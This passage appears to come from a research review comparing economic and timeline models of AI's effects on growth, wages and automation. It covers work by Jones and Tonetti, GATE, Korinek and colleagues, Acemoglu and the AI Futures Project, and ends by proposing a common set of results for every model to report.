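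| σ | Used by | Gain in GDP from unlimited software work | Gain in GDP from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | *GATE* | 3% | 87% |
| 0.75 | Nobody here; Jones and Tonetti show it for comparison | 6% | 238% |

These are illustrations, because the teams apply σ to somewhat different sets of tasks. At a σ of 1, the gain would be infinite, and Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

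Jones and Tonetti generate a growth path by letting automation spread over time. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Output rises, a fixed share of it pays for research, and research produces more ideas.

The speed of this process depends on how much faster machines improve than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year since 1950. If AI continues that pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points. If the whole economy behaved like that industry, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

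Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the whole loop, which they call Φ:

Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] × [θ_L + θ_K × k/(1 − k)]

The first bracket measures how well research spending produces ideas: λ is the return to spending, and φ is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder. In the second bracket, θ_L and θ_K measure how much ideas improve people and machines, and k is capital's long-run share of income. For private business, the numbers are

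Φ = (1/3) × [0.5 + 4.13 × 0.364/0.636] ≈ 0.95

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is 0.95, growth instead approaches a steady 19 percent a year, but so slowly that people alive today would see little of the change. Φ is about 2 for the computer industry.

Because Φ is so close to 1, small errors matter, and the March 2026 draft seems to contain one. Jones and Tonetti calculate k from a parameter that the draft lists as 3.46. That value gives a k of 0.41 and a Φ of 1.13, which would mean an explosion. The value listed for the neighboring parameter, 3.93, reproduces their published results, so the two values are probably swapped. A convener who rebuilt the model from the paper without asking for the code could wrongly predict an explosion.

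The data are also less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement heroic. If the true rate of automation was half the rate it gave, their estimate for private business falls from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year.

The March draft warns that its numbers may change, and apparently they have. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written in July, reports 13 percent growth by 2040 in the draft's fastest scenario, up from 9.6 percent in March. The blogger expects automation to come earlier, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

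Other critics want different equations, and changing σ wouldn't answer their objections. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all tasks together, whereas in practice companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. A single stock also leaves no way for better AI to improve AI in particular. The model has no digital workers either, whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labor.

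### When AI also produces ideas

Growth could speed up because machines build more machines, or because machines do research. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the theory, find the case for machines building machines more robust. If machines can replace people in all production, the capital stock grows at a rate of

s × A − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If A is 1, people save 20 percent and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15 percent a year without a single new idea. Automating research alone might not be enough, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI can find them.

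*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software might help people design chips, and better chips might help people develop software. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

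Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on this model and give a condition for AI research alone. With computing power and human staff held constant, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Each term is a percentage response to a 1 percent change:

- e₁ is how much faster algorithms improve when existing algorithms are 1 percent more efficient. It is low if ideas are getting harder to find.
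- e₂ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are 1 percent more efficient.
- e₃ is how much faster algorithms improve when AI is 1 percent more capable.

With illustrative values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows unless companies keep adding people or chips. If e₃ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because AI has become more useful to researchers, the sum is 1.04 and progress accelerates even without them. A modest change in one term can therefore determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

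In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines take over the last weak links. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the weak links last.

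Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the condition already holds. They calculated that it would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, though the figure has been rising. It may already be too low, because they published it in September 2026, before METR's October assessment of faster progress at Anthropic.

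Another objection is that growth models overstate the effect of a very large increase in researchers. These models usually assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. If that proportion is 41 percent, a millionfold increase in researchers speeds up progress about a thousandfold. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this kind of extrapolation implausible, because people can divide research into only so many useful pieces at once, but it concludes that automated research would probably still lead to an explosion.

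### GATE's loop

GATE calculates AI's progress and the economy's growth together. *GATE* describes a loop with these steps:

1. Investment pays for chips, data centers and research.
2. These increase effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them.
4. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output.
5. Part of the output goes into further investment.

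An imaginary planner chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

GATE combines work on different tasks in the same way as Jones and Tonetti's model, with a σ of 0.61. The difference that workers make when they change tasks can be worked out by hand. Suppose that all tasks matter equally, and AI can do 30 percent of them without limit. If the people who used to do those tasks stay idle, the economy's combined labor input rises by a factor of

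(1/0.7)^(σ/(1 − σ)) ≈ 1.73

If workers move to the remaining tasks, each gets 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much labor, and the factor becomes 1.73 × 1.43 ≈ 2.47. Over five years, that is about 20 percent growth a year, and output can grow at that rate if investment keeps up.

With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the two factors are 1.17 and 1.66, so letting people change tasks matters about as much here as the choice of σ. The weak-links formula above leaves out the effect of people changing tasks because it holds the output of all other tasks constant.

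Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, were surprised by how easily it produces very fast growth. In the default run, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when 40 percent of tasks were automated.

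GATE's investment figures are hard to believe. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner would be worth enormous sums. Including the factors that hold back developers and investors lowers initial investment only to about 15 percent of world output.

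Potlogea and Ho can't say exactly why actual investment is so much lower. They see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but allow that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Their default run also produced 23 percent growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They offer GATE for qualitative lessons, and a convener should use it that way.

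One outside review, published by Epoch AI, praises the treatment of computing but objects to the constant σ, because AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable might later replace or supervise them, which would change the relation between human and machine work during a model run. The reviewer also wanted the model to include new tasks for people and a way to study taxes and subsidies on investment.

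In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer who thinks about takeoff finds the model too cautious. The reviewer calls some of its assumptions fatal because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people at research. When the reviewer ran the model on its website, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than their own median.

Potlogea and Ho have answered some criticisms of this kind. They ran GATE with much stronger bottlenecks and usually still got a large acceleration, though this doesn't test a σ that changes over time. They accept that GATE can't produce an explosion in software alone, because in the model software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent a year. They also argue that criticism from both sides supports moderate confidence in fast growth. Such criticism is a reason not to be certain, but nobody has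 shown that the errors on each side are of similar size, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Wages and jobs in three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' scenario model, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, gives the most detail on employment. The user chooses how AI progresses, and the model calculates the consequences for the United States up to 2030. It divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs, and all others. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers.

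| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Occasions on which people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each occasion | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
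| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The fall in labor's share in the extreme scenario can be checked by hand. AI takes over 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27 percent of workers' tasks. At the old prices, this would move 0.60 × 0.27, or 16 percent of all income, from labor to capital. But AI does the work for less than half the cost. With a σ of 0.5, firms don't buy enough extra work to make up for the lower price, and their spending on it falls to 67 percent of the old amount. Demand for machines also makes capital more expensive, which raises its share by another 7.5 percent. Labor's share is therefore

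1 − (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.27 × 0.67) × 1.075 ≈ 0.45

Labor's share of income is a quarter smaller and the economy is a third larger, so total labor income barely changes and almost all the gains go to owners of capital.

Employment follows from the same weak links. As cognitive work becomes cheap, the economy needs more of the work that AI can't do, such as construction and nursing care. The formula for labor demand in the other occupations is

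change in employment ≈ change in output per worker − σ × change in wages

with all three in logarithms. Solving the extreme scenario exactly, other occupations would eventually want about 39 percent more workers. About 15 of every 100 workers would have to change to a different kind of job.

Displaced cognitive workers can't all move to other occupations by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close only half the gap to their market level each year, so firms lay people off instead of paying them less. They also assume that switching to another group of occupations is hard. An unemployed person's search outside their own group is 17 percent as effective as a search within it in normal times, and only 4 percent as effective in the extreme scenario. By 2030, for every 100 people in the labor force, cognitive occupations have lost about 13 workers, other occupations have gained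 about 5, and 8 more people than usual are unemployed.

How hard it is for workers to switch jobs is partly a guess, since AI hasn't yet displaced them on that scale. The unemployment figure therefore depends on AI progress and on assumptions about hiring that a timeline model can't supply.

Research adds little in this scenario model. Even in the extreme scenario, extra research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger in 2030. Korinek also co-wrote the model in which automated research leads to infinite growth within six years. The results differ because the scenario model assumes that new ideas make people more productive but don't automate anything. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the inputs already. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate of the research effect is therefore likely too low. They also leave out robots, which is the main reason their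 scenarios stop in 2030.

Because AI capability is an input, the model can be run with anybody's expectations. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. With the median answers as inputs, the model's results were close to those of the substantial scenario.

### Putting the models on the same path

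Only some of the models accept a forecast of AI progress as an input, so a convener can't simply give every team the same one.

| Model | AI capability | What a convener can vary directly |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's multiplication | Input | Share of tasks affected; cost saving |
| Jones and Tonetti | Result of research and of the relative cost of machines | How fast machines improve; σ; whether some tasks always need people |
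| Davidson and colleagues | Automation is an input in the simulation; technological progress is a result | How much research AI automates in each sector |
| *GATE* | Result of investment | Training requirements; limits on hardware; obstacles to investment |
| Korinek and colleagues | Input | What AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps, up to 2030 |

To run a scenario in which AI reaches a given level by 2030, Korinek and colleagues would only have to change their inputs. GATE's developers could probably bypass two of its three modules and enter the automated share of tasks in the third, which calculates output. Jones and Tonetti would have to adjust how fast machines improve until the automated share matched the scenario. These changes would make the economic results comparable, but they would remove the effect of growth on AI progress. To study that effect, a convener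 would need to set investment conditions and let capability vary, and GATE is the best suited of these models to such runs.

The teams would also have to agree on what counts as a task. Jones and Tonetti include work that machines took over generations ago, so by their count machines already did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023. Korinek and colleagues count only tasks that people still did in 2024. A scenario in which half of all tasks are automated would therefore be an enormous change in Korinek and colleagues' model, but in Jones and Tonetti's it would return automation to its level in the early 1970s.

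## What do the partial comparisons made so far show about why forecasts differ?

Researchers have made smaller comparisons that keep one thing fixed and change another. Economists have put new numbers into Acemoglu's formula, two forecasters have run the AI Futures Model with different settings, and Davidson's 2023 model has results from before and after a change in its data. A large survey also asked several groups how the same three AI scenarios would affect the US economy. Together, these comparisons show that forecasts can differ widely even when the equations are the same. They provide much less evidence about how much forecasts would differ if only the equations changed.

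### New numbers in Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks, that using it pays off for 23 percent of those, and that it then saves 27 percent of the labor cost. His average saving of 15.4 percent of total cost implies that labor makes up about 57 percent of the cost of these tasks. The ten-year gain in productivity is therefore

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

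or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into this formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year. *Ignore the doomsayers*, by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, gives the full range as 0.07 to 1.24 points. The bottom of that range is Acemoglu's estimate, and the top is about 18 times as high. Inputs don't have to be extreme to produce a range this wide, because their differences multiply. If three of the inputs can each vary 2.6-fold, their product can vary about 18-fold.

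Sometimes a single factor explains why forecasts differ. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's data, using the same formula for both. The two estimates use nearly identical values for the share of tasks and labor's share of income, so the gap comes from how much AI is assumed to help with each task. Acemoglu takes his value for this from controlled experiments.

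Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula. If AI raises productivity as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, it adds 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, it adds 1.3. Both figures are above their median from the formula. Aghion and colleagues call that median a lower bound because the formula leaves out AI that helps to produce new ideas. Including that effect requires another equation, whatever inputs are chosen.

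Other institutions have reused Acemoglu's approach, and Cunningham lists their main assumptions:

| Forecast | Work AI could affect | Part of it where AI pays off | Labor cost saving | Period | Result, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 20% of tasks | 23% | 27% | 10 years | 0.07 |
| IMF, Europe | 19.9% of tasks | 23% | 27% | 5 years | 0.2 |
| Penn Wharton, United States | 40% of GDP | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | To 2035 | 0.15 |

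The IMF's economists started from almost the same three numbers but assumed that the gain arrives in five years instead of ten, which by itself doubles the annual rate. They also ran scenarios with other estimates of what AI can do. Penn Wharton counts twice as much work as exposed to AI and gets about twice Acemoglu's result, though other differences may be canceling out. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton both took their 23 percent from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, so an error in that study would make both forecasts wrong in the same direction.

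The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief reviewed this literature before making their own forecast. Haskel and Corrado report that the estimates in that review range from 0.12 percentage points of annual labor productivity growth (Acemoglu) to 3.5 points (McKinsey), and that most of the studies use task-based accounting. The estimates in such a list may not cover the same technologies. Cunningham lists McKinsey's estimate as 0.1 to 0.6 points, apparently because the 3.5-point figure also counts automation technologies other than generative AI.

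The OECD's own forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 points of total factor productivity is at least 3.5 times Acemoglu's. It assumes a cost saving of 30 percent per task, which is close to Acemoglu's 27 percent of labor cost but about twice his 15.4 percent of total cost, so this assumption explains at most a factor of two. The rest must come from exposure, adoption and the OECD's model of industries, which Acemoglu's multiplication doesn't have. In that model, cheaper output from one industry lowers costs in others, but industries that gain little from AI also become a larger share of the economy and hold back the average. These effects work in opposite directions, so the published totals don't show whether the industry model raised or lowered the forecast.

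### Kokotajlo and Lifland's settings

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Some of that gap came from adjustments they made outside the model. With every parameter at its median, the model gave June 2028 for Kokotajlo and November 2029 for Lifland. To explain the difference to a reader of the project's blog, Lifland took Kokotajlo's settings and replaced the most important ones with his own.

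| Setting | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Effect of switching to Lifland's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months | 4.5 months | Automated Coder moves from June to October 2028 |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs, at 80 percent success | 1 year | 125 years | Automated Coder moves from October 2028 to December 2029 |
| How quickly AI improves at research taste | 3.0 | 2.1 | Automated Coder to superintelligence takes 1.75 years instead of 1 |

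Two numbers therefore account for the whole gap in the model's Automated Coder dates, plus an extra month. Few disagreements about AI have been explained this precisely, and this explanation took only a few runs of the model.

The 125-fold disagreement about the required horizon has a surprisingly small effect in the model. Going from 1 year to 125 years takes seven doublings. These take 14 months in the model, because successive doublings get easier and AI speeds up the research. In a plain extrapolation of METR's trend, at a steady 4.5 months per doubling, they would take 31 months. The effect of a disagreement about an input therefore depends on the model as well as the input.

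Part of this disagreement may also be about units. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder to need less reliability, but he also thinks the two of them count time differently for tasks that many people do in parallel. If 100 engineers spend a year on a project, one forecaster might call it a one-year task and another a 100-year task. They could agree about what the AI must be able to do and still enter very different numbers.

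Lifland changed the settings in only one order, and another order could have divided the 18 months differently. The forecasters may also have chosen some parameters because they gave plausible dates, in which case those parameters don't explain the dates. In its August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the results of a simplified model when he set his values for coding uplift.

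Knowing the source of a disagreement hasn't ended it. A reader of the August update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that the gap between the two forecasters' medians for AI that matches top experts hadn't narrowed. Lifland agreed that the gap in years had stayed about the same and called this somewhat concerning. The two forecasters work in the same small organization and use the same model, so teams with different models will probably not converge just because an exercise shows them where they differ.

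### Davidson's model with newer data

Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures forecasters report that with the newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

If the new median is 2030, the wait from 2023 shrinks from 17 years to 7. With steady growth and a fixed training requirement, effective compute would have to grow about 2.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale to account for this, or fiftyfold a year instead of the fivefold Davidson might have expected. In his model, a much smaller underestimate of growth is enough, because faster early growth means AI starts speeding up research sooner.

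Updating Davidson's model produces the largest shift in dates in any of the comparisons, which shows how misleading it is to compare forecasts from different years. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings, so it looks faster than Davidson's published model, which gives 2040, but slower than the updated version. A fair comparison requires both models to use data from the same date.

Because compute and algorithms both changed, the update doesn't show how much each contributed. It also can't show whether Davidson's equations are right. With different equations, the same data might have moved the forecast by two years or by fifteen.

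### The same scenarios for everyone

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 in policy research. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. Only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known.

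Everyone read the same descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
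- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The coding part of the slow scenario already looks outdated compared with the 27-hour horizons METR measured in November, though METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

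The median forecasts for annual US growth were very similar across groups:

| Group | Expected growth, 2025–29 | Under rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | Under rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' forecast under rapid progress as about 4 percent. Forecasts differed more among people in the same group than between groups.

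Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, merged the slow and moderate scenarios, and pooled the results. They split the pooled distribution's variance by source. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, about 84 percent of the variance was each person's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent was disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent was disagreement about which scenario would happen. So 98 percent of the disagreement between people was about what AI would do to the economy.

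That result follows largely from how little growth the economists expected from rapid progress. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. They expected growth to be about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the others, so that range of probabilities changes the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. In the moderate scenario alone, the middle half of the growth forecasts ranged from 2.2 to 3.0 percent, a difference of 0.8 points. If the economists had instead expected the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's forecast, the same disagreement about probabilities would have changed the overall forecast by about two points.

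Cunningham compared published forecasts, including some with growth of 18 and 30 percent, and concluded the opposite, that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics." When the effects of advanced AI are that large, a growth forecast depends heavily on whether advanced AI arrives. Both conclusions can be correct for the forecasts they describe.

The survey may also have encouraged cautious answers. The interface prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. The median forecast of 2.5 percent was almost the same as the recent average of 2.4 percent. Everyone saw the historical data, so there is no comparison group to show how large any effect was. If the display pulled the forecasts for rapid progress toward past growth, it also narrowed the gap between scenarios and reduced the measured importance of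 beliefs about AI progress. The pooled distributions were also capped at 10 percent growth to limit the influence of outliers, so they couldn't fully reflect a forecast as high as GATE's.

Respondents may also have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario combines software and robots, and the written explanations show that some respondents assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than the scenario described. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect because most of the departures went in that direction.

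A bigger problem for an intercomparison is that the survey's scenarios describe what AI can do but leave each respondent to decide how quickly businesses would adopt it. Disagreement about adoption therefore counts as disagreement about economic effects, even though adoption is an input in Acemoglu's formula and in the scenario model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. The survey's division between AI progress and economic effects doesn't match the division between inputs and equations, so its results can't settle how much the equations matter.

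The survey asked about adoption separately, which allows a rough comparison with that scenario model. Under rapid progress, economists expected people to use generative AI in 24 percent of their working hours by 2030. In the model's substantial scenario, people use AI for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of tasks, and GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than without AI, or about 1.6 points of extra growth a year over five years. The economists expected twice as much use as in the model, but only 1.3 points more growth than under slow progress. Either they think AI helps less each time someone uses it, or they expect other problems that the model leaves out. In their explanations, they mentioned trade wars, social unrest and shortages of energy and chips. To tell which is right, somebody would have to ask economists how much they expect each use to help.

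### Changing the equations

All the model comparisons above keep the equations fixed, so only inputs could explain the differences they found. They don't show that inputs matter more than equations, and two cases where economists or forecasters changed the equations suggest the opposite.

When the AI Futures forecasters replaced their earlier model in December 2025, the forecast date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They attribute about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, and one to including the computing power needed for experiments. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, and other parameter changes added the last. Roughly three years therefore came from changes to the equations and two from changes to the inputs, although part of the change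 in the equations was a bug fix.

The economic example comes from the Bank for International Settlements. Its economists assumed that AI adds 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for ten years, partly on the basis of Goldman Sachs' estimate. That compounds to 16 percent. Their model adds investment and the links between industries, and its GDP ends up almost 30 percent higher. The equations nearly doubled the effect without any new assumption about AI. (Cunningham's list includes this forecast and Goldman Sachs' as separate entries, though one is partly an input to the other.)

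For Acemoglu and GATE, the gap is so large that even the way of splitting it changes the answer. A rough calculation can stand in for the missing runs. Suppose GATE's equations received Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks, with AI doing those tasks without limit and people moving to the rest. With GATE's elasticity of substitution, labor input would rise by a factor of

(1/0.954)^(0.61/0.39) × (1/0.954) ≈ 1.13

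If investment keeps up, that adds about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth over ten years. GATE's default run adds about 27 points, and the remaining 26 come from automating more tasks. By this calculation, different inputs explain almost all of the gap between the forecasts.

If 60 percent of tasks, about the share needed for GATE's fastest growth, is put into Acemoglu's formula with his own saving of 15.4 percent, the result is 9 percent over ten years, or about 0.9 points a year. That is only 0.8 points a year more than his published forecast. By this calculation, the difference in equations accounts for the remaining 26 points, which is almost the whole gap between the two forecasts.

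Both calculations are right. Acemoglu's formula gives a small result however many tasks AI takes over, as long as each saves little, and GATE gives a fairly small result as long as AI takes over few tasks. Very fast growth requires both GATE's equations and its inputs. The calculations also treat the saving per task differently. The first replaces Acemoglu's 15.4 percent with unlimited AI labor, as if that were part of GATE's equations, while the second keeps the 15.4 percent. Before anyone runs a model, a convener would need to decide whether the saving is an input or part of the equations, because afterwards each team could choose the classification that suits its view.

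## Which results should every model report?

Before anyone runs a model, the convener has to decide what every team will report and in what units. Without that agreement, comparisons can mislead. AI Frontiers compared Korinek's annual growth rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total, which made a 250-fold gap look 25-fold. The gap is even wider over the whole decade. Ten years of 18 percent growth would leave output 5.2 times as high, against 1.2 times with 2 percent growth. AI would then have made output about 330 percent higher than the 2 percent economy's, a gain some 460 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent.

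AI Frontiers also drew several forecasts on one chart as paths of US GDP, although Epoch AI had forecast world output and McKinsey had forecast productivity in 47 countries. AI Frontiers disclosed this below the chart. A protocol can prevent such mix-ups by requiring levels instead of growth rates, which anyone can calculate from the levels. Each model's results would include the real GDP of a named country in each year, with 2025 set to 100, and the same series from a run without AI.

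### The headline results are different quantities

Consistent units don't make results comparable if the models forecast different things. Some headline results are dates for milestones, such as the Automated Coder, 99 percent automation of AI research (Kwa) and AI that can do all cognitive tasks (Davidson). Others are economic measures, such as growth in gross world product (GATE) and a ten-year gain in productivity (Acemoglu).

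Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when widely sold products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. AI researchers usually forecast the capability, and economists forecast its economic effects. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

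Milestones also need exact tests, because another team can't forecast the same milestone from a short description alone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the Automated Coder must match the output of a company's human programmers working without AI, while using no more than 5 percent of the company's computing power. A later milestone is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To pass, the AI must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at the same time, using no more than half of the country's AI computing power.

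### Translating between Kwa's curve and Davidson's gap

Some results can be converted into one another, such as Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between 20 and 100 percent of cognitive tasks and Kwa's logistic curve. On that curve, going from an automated share f₁ to a share f₂ takes an increase in effective compute of

exp( [ln(f₂/(1 − f₂)) − ln(f₁/(1 − f₁))] / v )

where v is the speed of automation. For 20 and 99 percent, the difference in the square brackets is 4.60 + 1.39 = 5.98, so the increase is exp(5.98/v). The table also shows how long each increase would take if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the initial rate in Kwa's model.

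| | Increase in effective compute | Time at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, 1/v = 1.5 | 8,000-fold | 3.5 years |
| Kwa, 1/v = 2.5 | 3-million-fold | 5.8 years |
| Kwa, 1/v = 4.2 | 80-billion-fold | 9.8 years |
| Davidson, 20 to 100 percent | 10,000-fold | 3.6 years |

Davidson's gap corresponds to a 1/v of about 1.54, almost the fastest automation that Kwa considers. But Kwa counts only AI research tasks, while Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020 (2022 in a summary of the same work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*). Work across the whole economy is probably more varied than AI research, so Davidson's gap should be the larger of the two. Instead, it is near the bottom of Kwa's range, which suggests a real disagreement about how evenly AI's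 abilities develop.

The endpoints also differ. Kwa's curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so 99 percent is used as a substitute for 100. Raising the threshold to 99.9 percent in Kwa's model would require 32 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 16,000 times as much if 1/v is 4.2. Under the protocol, modelers should therefore report the automated share in every year, for a fixed list of tasks, so that readers can choose their own thresholds.

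### A short list in three layers

A short list of results could cover most of the models, though no single result would suit them all. The list might start with quantities that anyone can check within a year or two, followed by capability milestones and then economic outcomes. The early quantities show whether a model is already inaccurate, long before its main forecast can be tested.

| Result, for each year | What the protocol must fix | Who would leave it blank |
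|---|---|---|
| **Observable soon** | | |
| Computation used in the largest training run | Which stages of training count | Acemoglu; Jones and Tonetti; Korinek and colleagues |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Version of the index | The same three |
| Coding uplift | Whether it means more programmers or faster ones | Most growth models |
| Revenue of the leading AI developer | Whose sales count | Kwa; most growth models |
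| **Capability** | | |
| Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | List of tasks, as of a past date | Most growth models |
| Share of US remote jobs that AI could do | Preparation time and computing budget | Kwa; Acemoglu |
| **Economy** | | |
| Real GDP, with and without AI | Country; accounting rules | AI Futures Model; Kwa |
| Total factor productivity | Country | AI Futures Model; Kwa |
| Wages, employment and labor's share of income | Which workers count | AI Futures Model; Kwa; *GATE* as published |

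Effective compute is not on the list, although many of the models use it. It depends on how much computation better software saves at the same level of capability, so calculating it requires choosing a measure of capability. For that reason, the AI Futures Project now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index on its website by default. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into this single scale, so AI models can still be compared after some benchmarks have become too easy.

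Teams that work in effective compute can convert their results to index points. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, and in August it put the best score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a tenfold increase equals about 13 points and Davidson's gap about 54. The accuracy of the conversion depends on those growth rates, which change. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before.

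The index also comes in different versions. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in that Epoch AI analysis but 153.06 in the data for Epoch AI's frontier trend. The difference equals about three weeks of progress and is well within the margin of error, but it could affect whether a close forecast is counted as right.

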